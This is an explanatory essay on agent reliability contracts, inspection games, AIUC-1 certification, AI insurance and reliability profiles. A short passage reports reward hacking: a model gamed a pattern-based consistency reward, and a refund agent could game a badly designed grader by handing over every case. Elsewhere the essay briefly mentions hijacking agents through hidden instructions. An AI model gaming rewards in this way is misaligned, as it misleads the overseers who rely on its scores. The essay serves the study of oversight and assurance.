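*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) found little sign that training for success makes an agent worse at finding alternative solutions. Trained agents consistently outperformed the models they started from, even when both got many attempts at each task. If training had only made the agents repeat a narrow set of solutions, the original models should have caught up with more attempts. The result held for three training methods, but the named models had only four to eight billion parameters, and the training did not reward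 agents for succeeding on every attempt.

An agent can also become consistently wrong. In experiments with small models and a puzzle, *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) found that reinforcement learning made agents more decisive, but when the right action was initially rare, some training runs learned it and others didn't. The number of groups in which the new action was expected to win predicted which of 400 runs would succeed. Suppose the refund agent handles two-card refunds correctly once in 1,000 attempts. The chance that it never does so in 800 training attempts is 45%, and training then has nothing to reinforce. Two runs of the same recipe could therefore produce one agent that always gets these refunds right and another that always gets them wrong, and both would score perfectly on outcome consistency.

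Models can also exploit a reward for consistency. *CLARity* (2025) tested a reward for consistent reasoning that searched the text for fixed patterns. The model learned to write short answers that matched the patterns, and its accuracy fell by 11.4%. This reward concerned consistency within an answer, not across repeated runs, but a refund agent could exploit a badly designed reward for repeated success in a similar way. If the grader counted handing a case to a clerk as a success, the agent could get full marks by handing over every case.

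Training can reward an agent for declining to answer without making that always the best choice. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without severely lowering performance, especially in larger models. But a fixed reward builds one level of caution into the model. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that an earlier method, TruthRL, used a penalty equal to the reward for a correct answer, which sets the confidence threshold for answering at 50%. Another method trained a separate model for each penalty. The paper's own method trained models to follow stated confidence targets and largely preserved their general abilities. With this method, a developer could let customers who face different losses, such as the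 shoe retailer and the airline, set their own thresholds.

### Paying for tested quality

Better training doesn't help the hotel chain if host B then runs the model carelessly. Most hosts charge per token, so they earn the same for good and bad answers. *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) points out that a host can increase its profit by secretly using a cheaper model for some or all requests. Customers may attribute the bad answers to the randomness of language models. This is the moral hazard described at the start. To address it, the paper proposes making payment depend on a quality test.

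Suppose host B can save $2,000 a month by cutting corners, which raises the failure rate from 2% to 4%. The hotel chain checks a random sample of refunds each month and pays a bonus if the sample contains few enough errors. Taking care pays for the host if

bonus ≥ saving / (chance that a careful host passes − chance that a careless host passes).

The size of the sample makes a big difference:

| Refunds checked | Errors allowed | Careful host passes | Careless host passes | Smallest bonus that works | Cost of checks at $5 each |
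|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 98% | 96% | $100,000 | $5 |
| 50 | 1 | 74% | 40% | $6,000 | $250 |
| 200 | 5 | 79% | 19% | $3,300 | $1,000 |
| 500 | 14 | 92% | 10% | $2,400 | $2,500 |

The bonus can come out of the existing fee. If the chain pays host B $4,000 a month, it could make $3,300 of that conditional on passing a 200-refund test. A careful host would still fail in about 21% of months through bad luck, losing an average of $700 a month, so the chain would probably have to raise the total fee by that much. If the test checked only 50 refunds, the conditional payment would exceed the whole fee.

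Saig and colleagues prove that this link between payment and testing holds more generally. The contract with the lowest maximum payment uses the test with the smallest sum of two error rates: the chance of failing a good host and the chance of passing a bad one. The customer needs to know how often good and bad systems pass the test, but needs only an upper limit on how much the host could save.

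The researchers then calculated contracts from the benchmark scores of three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 and Code Llama models. Payments had to be higher for an easier set of programming problems than for a harder one because the large model's lead over the smaller ones was narrower on the easier set, which made substitution harder to detect. Not knowing the host's exact costs raised the payments by about 15%. For conversations that a model judge scored from 1 to 10, contracts designed to limit the maximum payment paid nothing for the worst answers, a basic fee for middling ones and more for the best.

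No real host signed these contracts, and the calculations assume that both sides know how each model performs on the test. They also leave out disputes over who caused a failure. If the hotel chain's own harness misreads a booking, host B would lose its bonus for something it can't control. Testing host B on fixed requests with agreed correct answers could avoid this, but host B might then recognise the requests.

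### Prices, guarantees and liability

Commercial terms can also penalise errors directly. With outcome-based pricing, the customer pays for a completed result, such as a resolved ticket, instead of for tokens. With a service-level guarantee, the supplier promises to meet a measured standard and usually credits the customer if it doesn't. Liability terms make the supplier pay for the losses it causes.

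Suppose again that carelessness raises the failure rate from 2% to 4%, and that each wrong refund costs the retailer $200. The retailer then loses an extra $4.00 per refund on average. How much of this the developer bears depends on the contract, even if every error comes to light:

| Illustrative terms | Developer's extra loss from carelessness, per refund |
|---|---|
| Payment per token | None |
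| $1 for each correct refund | $0.02 |
| Credits only when the service is unavailable | None |
| A $10 credit for each wrong refund | $0.20 |
| Liability for the full loss | $4.00 |

If carelessness saves the developer $0.10 per refund, charging $1 for each correct refund isn't enough to prevent it. The developer loses only that $1 when a refund is wrong, while the mistake costs the retailer $200.

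The definition of an outcome can make this worse. If a ticket counts as resolved when the customer doesn't come back, the developer also gets paid when the agent gives excessive refunds. The retailer should pay the developer only for refunds that match its order and payment records.

An uptime guarantee covers only whether the service responds. It would not cover most of the faults described earlier, because the services kept responding, but with faulty answers or tool calls. A deployer that wants wrong answers covered needs a contract that defines them, specifies who checks for them and sets the payment.

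Full liability gives the developer the strongest reason to be careful, but it weakens the retailer's. A retailer that gets all its losses back has little reason to maintain its harness or check large refunds. Leaving it with part of each loss would preserve some of that incentive. A cap on liability limits the developer's incentive too. At a 4% failure rate, a retailer with 1,000 refunds a day loses $8,000 a day, so a cap of $48,000 would run out after six days. Further errors would then cost the developer nothing under the contract. Insurance can cover losses above what a developer could pay, though an insurer also has to find out how careful its customer is.

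### How often to inspect

All of these terms depend on someone finding the errors. Economists study how often to look as an inspection game, in which one side decides whether to cut corners and the other decides whether to inspect. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) explains that neither side settles on doing the same thing every time. Host B would behave if the hotel chain always inspected, making the inspections a waste of money, but would cut corners if the chain never inspected.

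Suppose cutting corners gains host B g = 2 each month, and it pays a fine of F = 10 if caught. An inspection costs the chain k = 1, and catching a violation is worth B = 5 to it. If the chain inspects with probability q, cutting corners earns the host 2 − 10q on average, which is zero at q = g/F = 20%. If the host cuts corners with probability p, an inspection earns the chain 5p − 1, which is zero at p = k/B = 20%. At these rates neither side can do better by changing its behaviour. Changing one value at a time gives:

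| Change | Inspections | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| Inspection costs 0.5 instead of 1 | 20% | 10% |
| Catch worth 10 instead of 5 | 20% | 10% |
| Fine of 20 instead of 10 | 10% | 20% |
| Cutting corners gains 1 instead of 2 | 10% | 20% |

Doubling the fine doesn't reduce violations, because the chain responds by inspecting half as often. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) calls this the "paradox of penalties". Cheaper inspections do reduce violations, which is a strong argument for automated tests. The theory probably understates the value of fines, though. In laboratory experiments cited in the paper, higher punishments reduced inspections, as predicted, but offenders also responded to them more than predicted.

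Inspections can also miss violations. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an auditor who inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and detects 80% of the faults in those. The chance of catching a particular fault is 0.8 × 8/20 = 32% in one audit and about 69% over three annual audits. If host B's inspections were equally weak, inspections and violations in the game would both rise from 20% to 62.5%. The book recommends improving detection or targeting rather than adding auditors. In its example, however, perfect detection would raise the chance of catching the fault in one audit only to 40%, while inspecting 16 controls would raise it to 64%. Automated checks may therefore help most by making it practical to inspect everything.

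The result changes if the chain can commit to an inspection rate in advance. Suppose it announces that it will inspect in a random 21% of months, and host B believes it. Cutting corners now earns the host 2 − 0.21 × 10 = −0.1, so the host complies every month instead of four months in five. Inspections cost the chain an average of 0.21 a month. Larger fines also become useful, because doubling the fine halves the inspection rate needed to keep violations at zero. *Audit Games* (2013) finds that an auditor who commits to a published strategy does better than in any equilibrium without commitment. The chain can publish its inspection rate as long as it picks the months at random.

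Deterrence lasts only while inspections are possible. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) models an inspector with a limited number of inspections and shows that if the inspector commits to a strategy, the other side complies as long as some inspections remain. If the chain bought three inspections for the year and used them all by August, host B could cut corners safely from September. The chain can avoid this by deciding at random each month whether to inspect, regardless of earlier inspections, but it then needs enough budget to cover an unlucky run of inspections.

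Honest mistakes also raise the necessary inspection rate. In the 200-refund test above, a careful host fails 21% of the time and a careless one 81%, so carelessness raises the chance of a fine by only about 60 percentage points. The chain would have to inspect in at least 2/(0.60 × 10), or about 33%, of months. A careful host would still pay about 0.7 a month in fines on average, and might refuse the contract unless the chain paid it a higher fee.

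Keeping the promise to inspect is harder. Once host B behaves, each inspection costs the chain money and finds nothing, so the chain is tempted to skip the next one. It could prepay an outside auditor and pick the inspection months at random. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* notes that delegating inspections to someone paid separately can restore commitment, but the inspector and the inspected company may then collude.

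## Audits, certificates and insurance

An auditor who tests host B for the hotel chain can share the result with the host's other customers. If 200 firms using host B each paid a clerk $1,000 a year to check 200 refunds, they would spend $200,000 in total, and a clean result would let each firm rule out only failure rates above about 1.5%. A single auditor could check 2,995 refunds for about $15,000, or $75 per firm, and a clean result would rule out rates above 0.1%.

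The shared test can replace private checks only for what the customers have in common, so the airline would still have to test its own harness and fare rules. The audit report also has to list the model snapshot, numerical precision, serving software and settings, or the hotel chain can't tell whether the result applies to the service it buys.

The auditor needs access to logs and configuration that customers can't see, and must not lose business by reporting a fault. Someone has to repeat the test when the system changes. Host B also has to lose something if it fails, such as its certificate or its public reputation. Otherwise it has no more reason to take care than it had before the audit.

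### How AIUC-1 works

In 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco start-up, launched AIUC-1, a certificate that applies this idea to AI agents. According to Fortune (2025), AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, joined Anthropic in 2022 as its first product and sales hire, and co-founder Rajiv Dattani was chief operating officer of METR, which measures models' time horizons.

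AIUC-1 certifies a particular agent or system of agents, whereas ISO 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. AIUC-1 has more than 50 controls (required safeguards), according to *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* by Lenny Zeltser, a security executive. The controls cover six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. A certificate doesn't show how much reliability contributed to the result.

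The process has these steps:

| Step | Who does it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The vendor, working with an auditor | They define the agent or product to assess and review its architecture |
| Audit | An accredited audit firm | It examines production code, configuration, logs and documents, and writes a report |
| Technical test | AIUC | It runs thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents |
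| Certificate | AIUC | It decides whether to certify the agent |
| Retests | AIUC | It tests the agent's behaviour every quarter between annual audits |
| Insurance | AIUC and other insurers | They can offer cover for losses the agent causes |

Schellman (2026), a firm that audits computer security, became the first authorised auditor in February 2026. BSI, the British standards body, also offers the audit of operational controls. A third auditor, the accounting firm Sensiba (2026), received full accreditation in November after a "witness audit", in which AIUC watched it assess Cresta, a customer-service platform. AIUC accredits the auditors itself, whereas separate accreditation bodies approve the firms that certify companies against ISO 42001.

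Quarterly retests are more frequent than most security audits, but they can easily miss a temporary fault. If AIUC tests an agent on one day every 91 days, a fault that lasts d days has a d/91 chance of being present on a test day. Anthropic's routing bug of August 2025 lasted about 44 days from its introduction to its complete fix, so it would have had a 48% chance. The bug that made Claude Code forget its reasoning lasted 15 days (16%), and the limit on reply length lasted four (4%). Even if a fault is present on a test day, the test has to be sensitive enough to detect it. Retesting after each known change would catch more faults, and random test dates would stop a vendor from preparing for the test.

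Zeltser advises buyers to check which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the auditor covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results, since the certificate reflects only the annual audit. Some controls in the safety and society areas depend on judgement, and a vendor can satisfy them with documents alone.

### The ElevenLabs policy and the accountants

In February 2026, ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices and voice agents, became the first company to use an insurance policy based on AIUC-1. AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026) describes more than 5,000 adversarial simulations, including false statements and attempts to hijack an agent through hidden instructions. The policy can cover the actions of agents that ElevenLabs' customers deploy, for example when an agent gives a caller wrong information.

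AIUC said the tests had "proved the robustness" of the product, but it did not publish the number of failures. Five thousand independent trials without a failure would rule out failure rates above 0.06% on such attacks, but would not put an upper limit on how often an agent misunderstands an ordinary caller. ElevenLabs' customers have deployed more than three million voice agents, each with its own instructions and tools, so the tests can't have covered every setup in use.

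The announcement also omits the premium, the maximum payout and the exclusions. Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million* reports that AIUC claimed at its launch to offer cover of up to $50 million, backed by other insurers. Buyers can't infer the limit of the ElevenLabs policy from that figure.

In October 2026, AIUC partnered with the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants. The two organisations call their offering the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents, according to Bramwell (2026) in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*. The offering combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). SOC 2, which the AICPA governs, is a widely used report on a service company's general controls, such as who can access customer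 data.

The combination makes sense because AIUC-1 covers risks specific to agents, which SOC 2 does not. It also gives AIUC access to a profession with established rules on independence. But those rules don't remove the conflicts of interest from AIUC's own roles. Sensiba still described AIUC as the accrediting body two weeks after the partnership became public.

There appears to be no public record of how often applicants fail AIUC-1, how often certified agents fail in use, whether AIUC has withdrawn a certificate, or whether an insurer has paid a claim under a linked policy. The announcements by AIUC, Schellman, Sensiba and certified companies contain none of this information. The scheme is young, so a lack of claims wouldn't prove much. Without failure rates for certified and uncertified agents doing similar work, outsiders can't tell whether the certificate predicts reliability.

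### Who has a reason to find faults?

The vendor decides what counts as an agent, which agent to certify and which auditor to hire. Zeltser notes that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent". The developer of the refund agent could therefore get the retailer's standard version certified and advertise the certificate to the airline, even though the airline's engineers have rewritten the harness. Audit firms compete for repeat business, and Zeltser warns that promises of "fast and easy" audits have threatened the credibility of SOC reports.

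Zeltser's most serious objection is that AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. He cites Zack Korman, who argues that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. Zeltser compares the arrangement to that of the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Bond issuers paid those agencies to rate their bonds, which contributed to inflated ratings.

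AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, since losses on certified agents would hit AIUC directly. The rating agencies, by contrast, did not have to cover investors' losses when a highly rated bond failed. The founders' argument holds if AIUC bears enough of the losses. Suppose that passing a weak agent earns AIUC $50,000 in fees and adds $400,000 to expected claims. AIUC would lose $350,000 by passing the agent if it paid every claim, but would gain $10,000 if it paid only 10% of the claims and other insurers paid the rest. It would lose money by passing the agent only if it paid more than 12.5% of the claims.

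AIUC has attributed the ElevenLabs cover to "leading insurers" but hasn't specified its own share. Those insurers also have a reason to reject a lax certificate, but they may need years of claims to recognise one, while the certification fees arrive immediately. Insurance gives AIUC no incentive to certify strictly when a certified company buys no policy, or when each loss is too small to claim. If a policy pays only for losses above $10,000, thousands of separate $200 refund errors may never produce a claim.

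Audit firms have several connections to the scheme as well. Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI software to auditors, announced that its agents had earned the certificate after an audit by Schellman. It also said that its platform supports AIUC-1 audits, and quoted Schellman's chief executive praising the company's testing. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, has had one of its AI systems certified and is joining the consortium that helps shape the standard. Firms that sell audits, use the certificate in their marketing and help shape the standard have little reason to make the certificate look weak, though none of this shows that an auditor has passed a bad agent.

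Several changes would make these conflicts less important. Customers or a regulator could choose the auditor and pay it from a common fund. A separate laboratory could repeat a random sample of AIUC's tests. AIUC could also publish how many agents fail, which would help buyers tell a strict certifier from a lenient one even if the vendor keeps paying.

### How premiums can reward care

A premium can give a developer a reason to be careful before anything goes wrong. Suppose a major failure of the refund agent would cost $5 million, and the yearly chance of one is 1% with a careful developer and 3% with a careless one. The expected yearly losses are then $50,000 and $150,000, which would also be the premiums if we ignore the insurer's expenses and profit. If taking care costs the developer $60,000 a year, the $100,000 discount makes it worthwhile.

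The insurer has to recognise which developers are careful, though. If half are careful and it can't tell them apart, it will charge everyone $100,000. An insured developer then saves $60,000 by being careless and pays the same premium. A certificate improves on this only to the extent that careless developers fail the test:

| Test | Careful developers who pass | Careless developers who pass | Premium with certificate | Premium without | Average saving from taking care |
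|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | $100,000 | $0 |
| Lenient | 90% | 60% | $90,000 | $130,000 | $12,000 |
| Strict | 95% | 10% | $60,000 | $145,000 | $72,000 |
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | $50,000 | $150,000 | $100,000 |

The lenient certificate earns a discount of $40,000, but taking care raises a developer's chance of getting it by only 30 percentage points. The average saving is therefore $12,000, which doesn't cover the $60,000 cost of taking care. Under the strict test, taking care saves more than it costs on average, although a tenth of careless developers still pass.

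A flat premium can also drive careful customers away. In this example they would pay $100,000 for cover that costs the insurer $50,000, while careless customers would pay less than their cover costs. If the careful customers leave, the insurer has to raise the premium to $150,000. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) identifies the same problem for agents and proposes setting premiums from traces, the detailed records of what each agent did. A retailer whose agent always checks a customer's identity could then pay less than one whose agent sometimes skips the check. The insurer would need reliable access to those records, which may contain customers' private data.

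Insurers could also pay for checks that no single customer would buy. LawAI, a research institute, gives the example of a fire-resistant house, which also protects its neighbours. The owner ignores this benefit, but an insurer covering the whole street gains from it. In the earlier example of small shops, one shop would not spend $420 on checks that saved it $300, but an insurer covering two such shops would save $600 from the same checks. With 100 shops it would save $30,000, so it could afford a much better test.

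### Why insurers struggle to set the price

An insurer can't learn much from one customer's claims when major failures are rare. Suppose it initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer is careful, and uses the yearly failure rates above of 1% for careful developers and 3% for careless ones. After ten years without a claim, the chance that the developer is careful rises only to 55%. By then, the developer will have replaced the model many times.

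An insurer gathers evidence faster from a large pool of customers. It would expect ten failures a year among 1,000 careful customers and 30 among 1,000 careless ones. But *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a report by AIUC and co-authors from AI companies, insurers and universities, notes that three model providers account for over 80% of deployments, so a defect in one model could affect thousands of policyholders at once. If all 1,000 customers used the same model and their failures had an intraclass correlation of 0.05, they would provide only as much evidence as about 20 independent customers.

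Shared failures also threaten the insurer. If failures are independent, 1,000 careful customers cost it about $50 million in a typical year, which it can collect in premiums. If one defect caused a failure at every customer in the same week, the insurer would owe $5 billion. Insurers therefore have good reason to cap their cover or charge more for a widely used model. A retailer can't reduce that extra charge by checking its own refunds.

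The report is also pessimistic about the usual practice of starting with limited cover and expanding it as loss data accumulate, because it expects agents to change too quickly for the data to keep up. It still considers explicit AI cover with limits in the billions of dollars achievable by 2030 if the industry shares incident data and develops common standards, catastrophe models and monitoring.

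Most insurance premiums don't currently reflect the risk of the policyholder's AI agent. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes, 2026) reports AIUC's finding that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may sit in conventional policies. This cover is "silent", meaning that the policy neither includes nor excludes AI losses. A retailer with such a policy may get a payout for its agent's mistakes, but it pays the same premium whether or not it tests the agent. AIUC sells an alternative to silent cover, so it benefits if insurers worry about this figure.

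The existing court cases don't provide much loss data either. Of the disputes Rosanes describes, one involves criminals who impersonated executives on video calls, and another involves false statements in Google's search summaries. Neither involves an agent making a mistake at its assigned job. He also mentions a Canadian tribunal that ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer after the airline's chatbot gave wrong information about a refund. That case is much closer to the refund agent, but the sum was small.

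Claims may also be slow to settle because several parties can be at fault. A deployer may blame the developer, and the developer may reply that the deployer misconfigured the agent or gave it too much access. Their insurers then have to decide whose policy pays. Dated logs of tool calls and configuration changes would help them decide.

### Insurers on both sides

Afroze reports that the insurers AIG and W.R. Berkley are moving to exclude AI liabilities from standard corporate policies. A standard form issued in January 2026 lets American general liability insurers exclude bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury caused by generative AI. Research by the broker Willis, cited by Rosanes, found that between January 2025 and January 2026 professional liability insurers moved from silent cover, where the policy doesn't mention AI, to either explicit terms or absolute exclusions.

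Under an exclusion, the retailer still benefits from a reliable agent because it bears its own losses in full. But the insurer no longer has a reason to inspect the agent, and victims may go uncompensated if a small company causes more damage than it can pay for.

Other companies are entering the market, including CFC, which according to Rosanes has added explicit AI terms to several kinds of policy. According to Newsmax, Armilla tests a company's models and reviews its risk management before offering cover, and declines anything related to medical diagnosis or mental health. Munich Re covers both developers and users of AI models. Its head of AI insurance, Michael von Gablenz, argues that no technical method can completely prevent errors because the models are statistical. He sees this as an opportunity and thinks the AI insurance market could become larger than the cyber insurance market.

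Armilla's approach is closest to the strict certificate in the table, since an agent can fail the test. Refusing whole categories of work is less informative, because it rejects careful medical companies along with careless ones.

Afroze proposes mutual insurance instead, modelled on the clubs that shipowners began forming in 1855 to share liabilities. The members of a mutual own the insurer, so a careless member raises the others' costs and gives them a reason to demand inspections. Even a mutual couldn't easily absorb the losses from a defect that hit all its members at once. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* therefore recommends that Congress prepare a federal backstop for catastrophic, correlated losses, similar to the one for nuclear accidents. It also calls for better data on the frequency and size of AI losses, which every insurer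 needs to set prices.

### Reliability profiles for financial services

Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) propose in more detail what an auditor should certify in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*. Hsu formerly led the US agency that supervises national banks, and MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks, sponsors the project. Their September working draft describes an Agent Reliability Profile, a document that contains a limited claim about one deployment.

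The Profile identifies the model version, harness, tools, credentials, host and responsible owner. It also states how autonomous the agent is, where it may operate, which actions it may and may not take, and which controls contain it. For the airline's agent, the claim might be that it handles refunds on the airline's own bookings, asks a clerk when uncertain, can't change anyone's account permissions, and has a $200 refund limit enforced by the payment tool. Testers can try to disprove each part, for example by asking the agent for a $300 refund.

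Hsu and colleagues want testers to report success, consistency, robustness, rule compliance and other measures separately, following the metrics of Rabanser and colleagues. They reject a composite score because a high average can hide a critical failure. Instead, the institution sets floors, or minimum acceptable results, before testing begins. An agent that fails a safety floor gets no Profile, even if it handles 99% of refunds correctly.

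Setting the floors in advance prevents a team that already knows its agent scored 94% from choosing a floor of 93%. The test can still be too easy, though. Each agent's test plan sets the floors and the number of runs, and if it requires no unauthorised payments in only ten runs, even an unreliable agent may pass. Readers therefore have to check the floor and the number of runs as well as the result.

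The evidence behind a Profile can have three levels:

| Level | Evidence | Who produces it |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Asserted | Documents and settings; nobody runs the agent | The institution |
| 2, Validated | Tests in the institution's own environment | The institution |
| 3, Verified | The same kind of tests, with a signed report | A qualified independent assessor |

Each of the four parts of the claim gets its own level, and the overall level is the lowest of the four. If an assessor has verified the airline's controls, but only the airline's documents support its claim about autonomy, the whole Profile is at Level 1. This prevents a vendor from advertising the level of its best-tested feature as the level of the entire agent.

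The draft is particularly strict about human approval. To claim that people approve every important action, a bank needs logs showing that reviewers take time and sometimes edit or reject proposals. Software that asks for approval is not enough. The bank may also plant harmless but incorrect proposals to measure how many the reviewers catch. If reviewers approve almost everything by reflex, the Profile has to describe the agent as more autonomous. By this standard, Anthropic's paid testers, who caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, would count as a weak safeguard.

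A Profile expires after a set period, or earlier if someone adds a more consequential action, removes a critical control, or changes the model or harness in a way that could alter the tested behaviour. This suits agents better than a fixed annual certificate. Early expiry still depends on someone noticing the change, so an unannounced update by the host could leave a Profile in force when it no longer describes the agent. As a partial remedy, Hsu and colleagues suggest automatically revoking each Profile after a set number of days unless the institution renews it.

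An independent assessor can also compare agents at different banks by running them in a shared test environment with hidden, changing scenarios. The shared conditions make the results comparable but differ from each bank's real system, so Hsu and colleagues report this benchmark separately and don't let it raise the headline level. The proposal has no track record yet, so nobody knows whether agents with a Level 3 Profile would fail less often. The draft also leaves the rules for qualifying assessors and preventing conflicts of interest to a later stage.

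### What public rules cover

Hsu and colleagues developed the Profile partly to fill a gap in public rules. In April 2026, the American banking agencies issued SR 26-2, guidance on managing model risk at banks. It excludes generative and agentic AI, for which it refers banks to their broader risk-management practices. This gives banks flexibility, but they no longer have a specific description of what supervisors expect from an agent.

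The European Union's AI Act goes further for uses it classes as high-risk. Once the rules for these uses take effect, providers will have to manage risks, keep logs, provide for human oversight and have their system assessed for conformity with the Act. They will also have to monitor how the system performs after they sell it. This last duty concerns reliability in use, while most of the others concern the provider's procedures and the system's design. Hsu and colleagues object that the Act doesn't measure the operational reliability of a deployed agent and requires human oversight without defining levels of autonomy. An ordinary refund agent would probably fall outside the high-risk category.

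The risk-management framework from NIST, the US standards agency, sets no metrics or pass marks. Outside auditors can certify a company under ISO 42001, but the certificate covers the company's management system. The refund agent's developer could legitimately hold this certificate while its agent got 4% of refunds wrong.

CSIS recommends that governments license independent verification organisations and speed up work on standards for them to audit against. Licensing wouldn't by itself require anyone to test refunds. But vendors that want an easy certificate have an incentive to keep hiring an auditor that repeatedly passes unreliable agents, and a public body could withdraw that auditor's licence.
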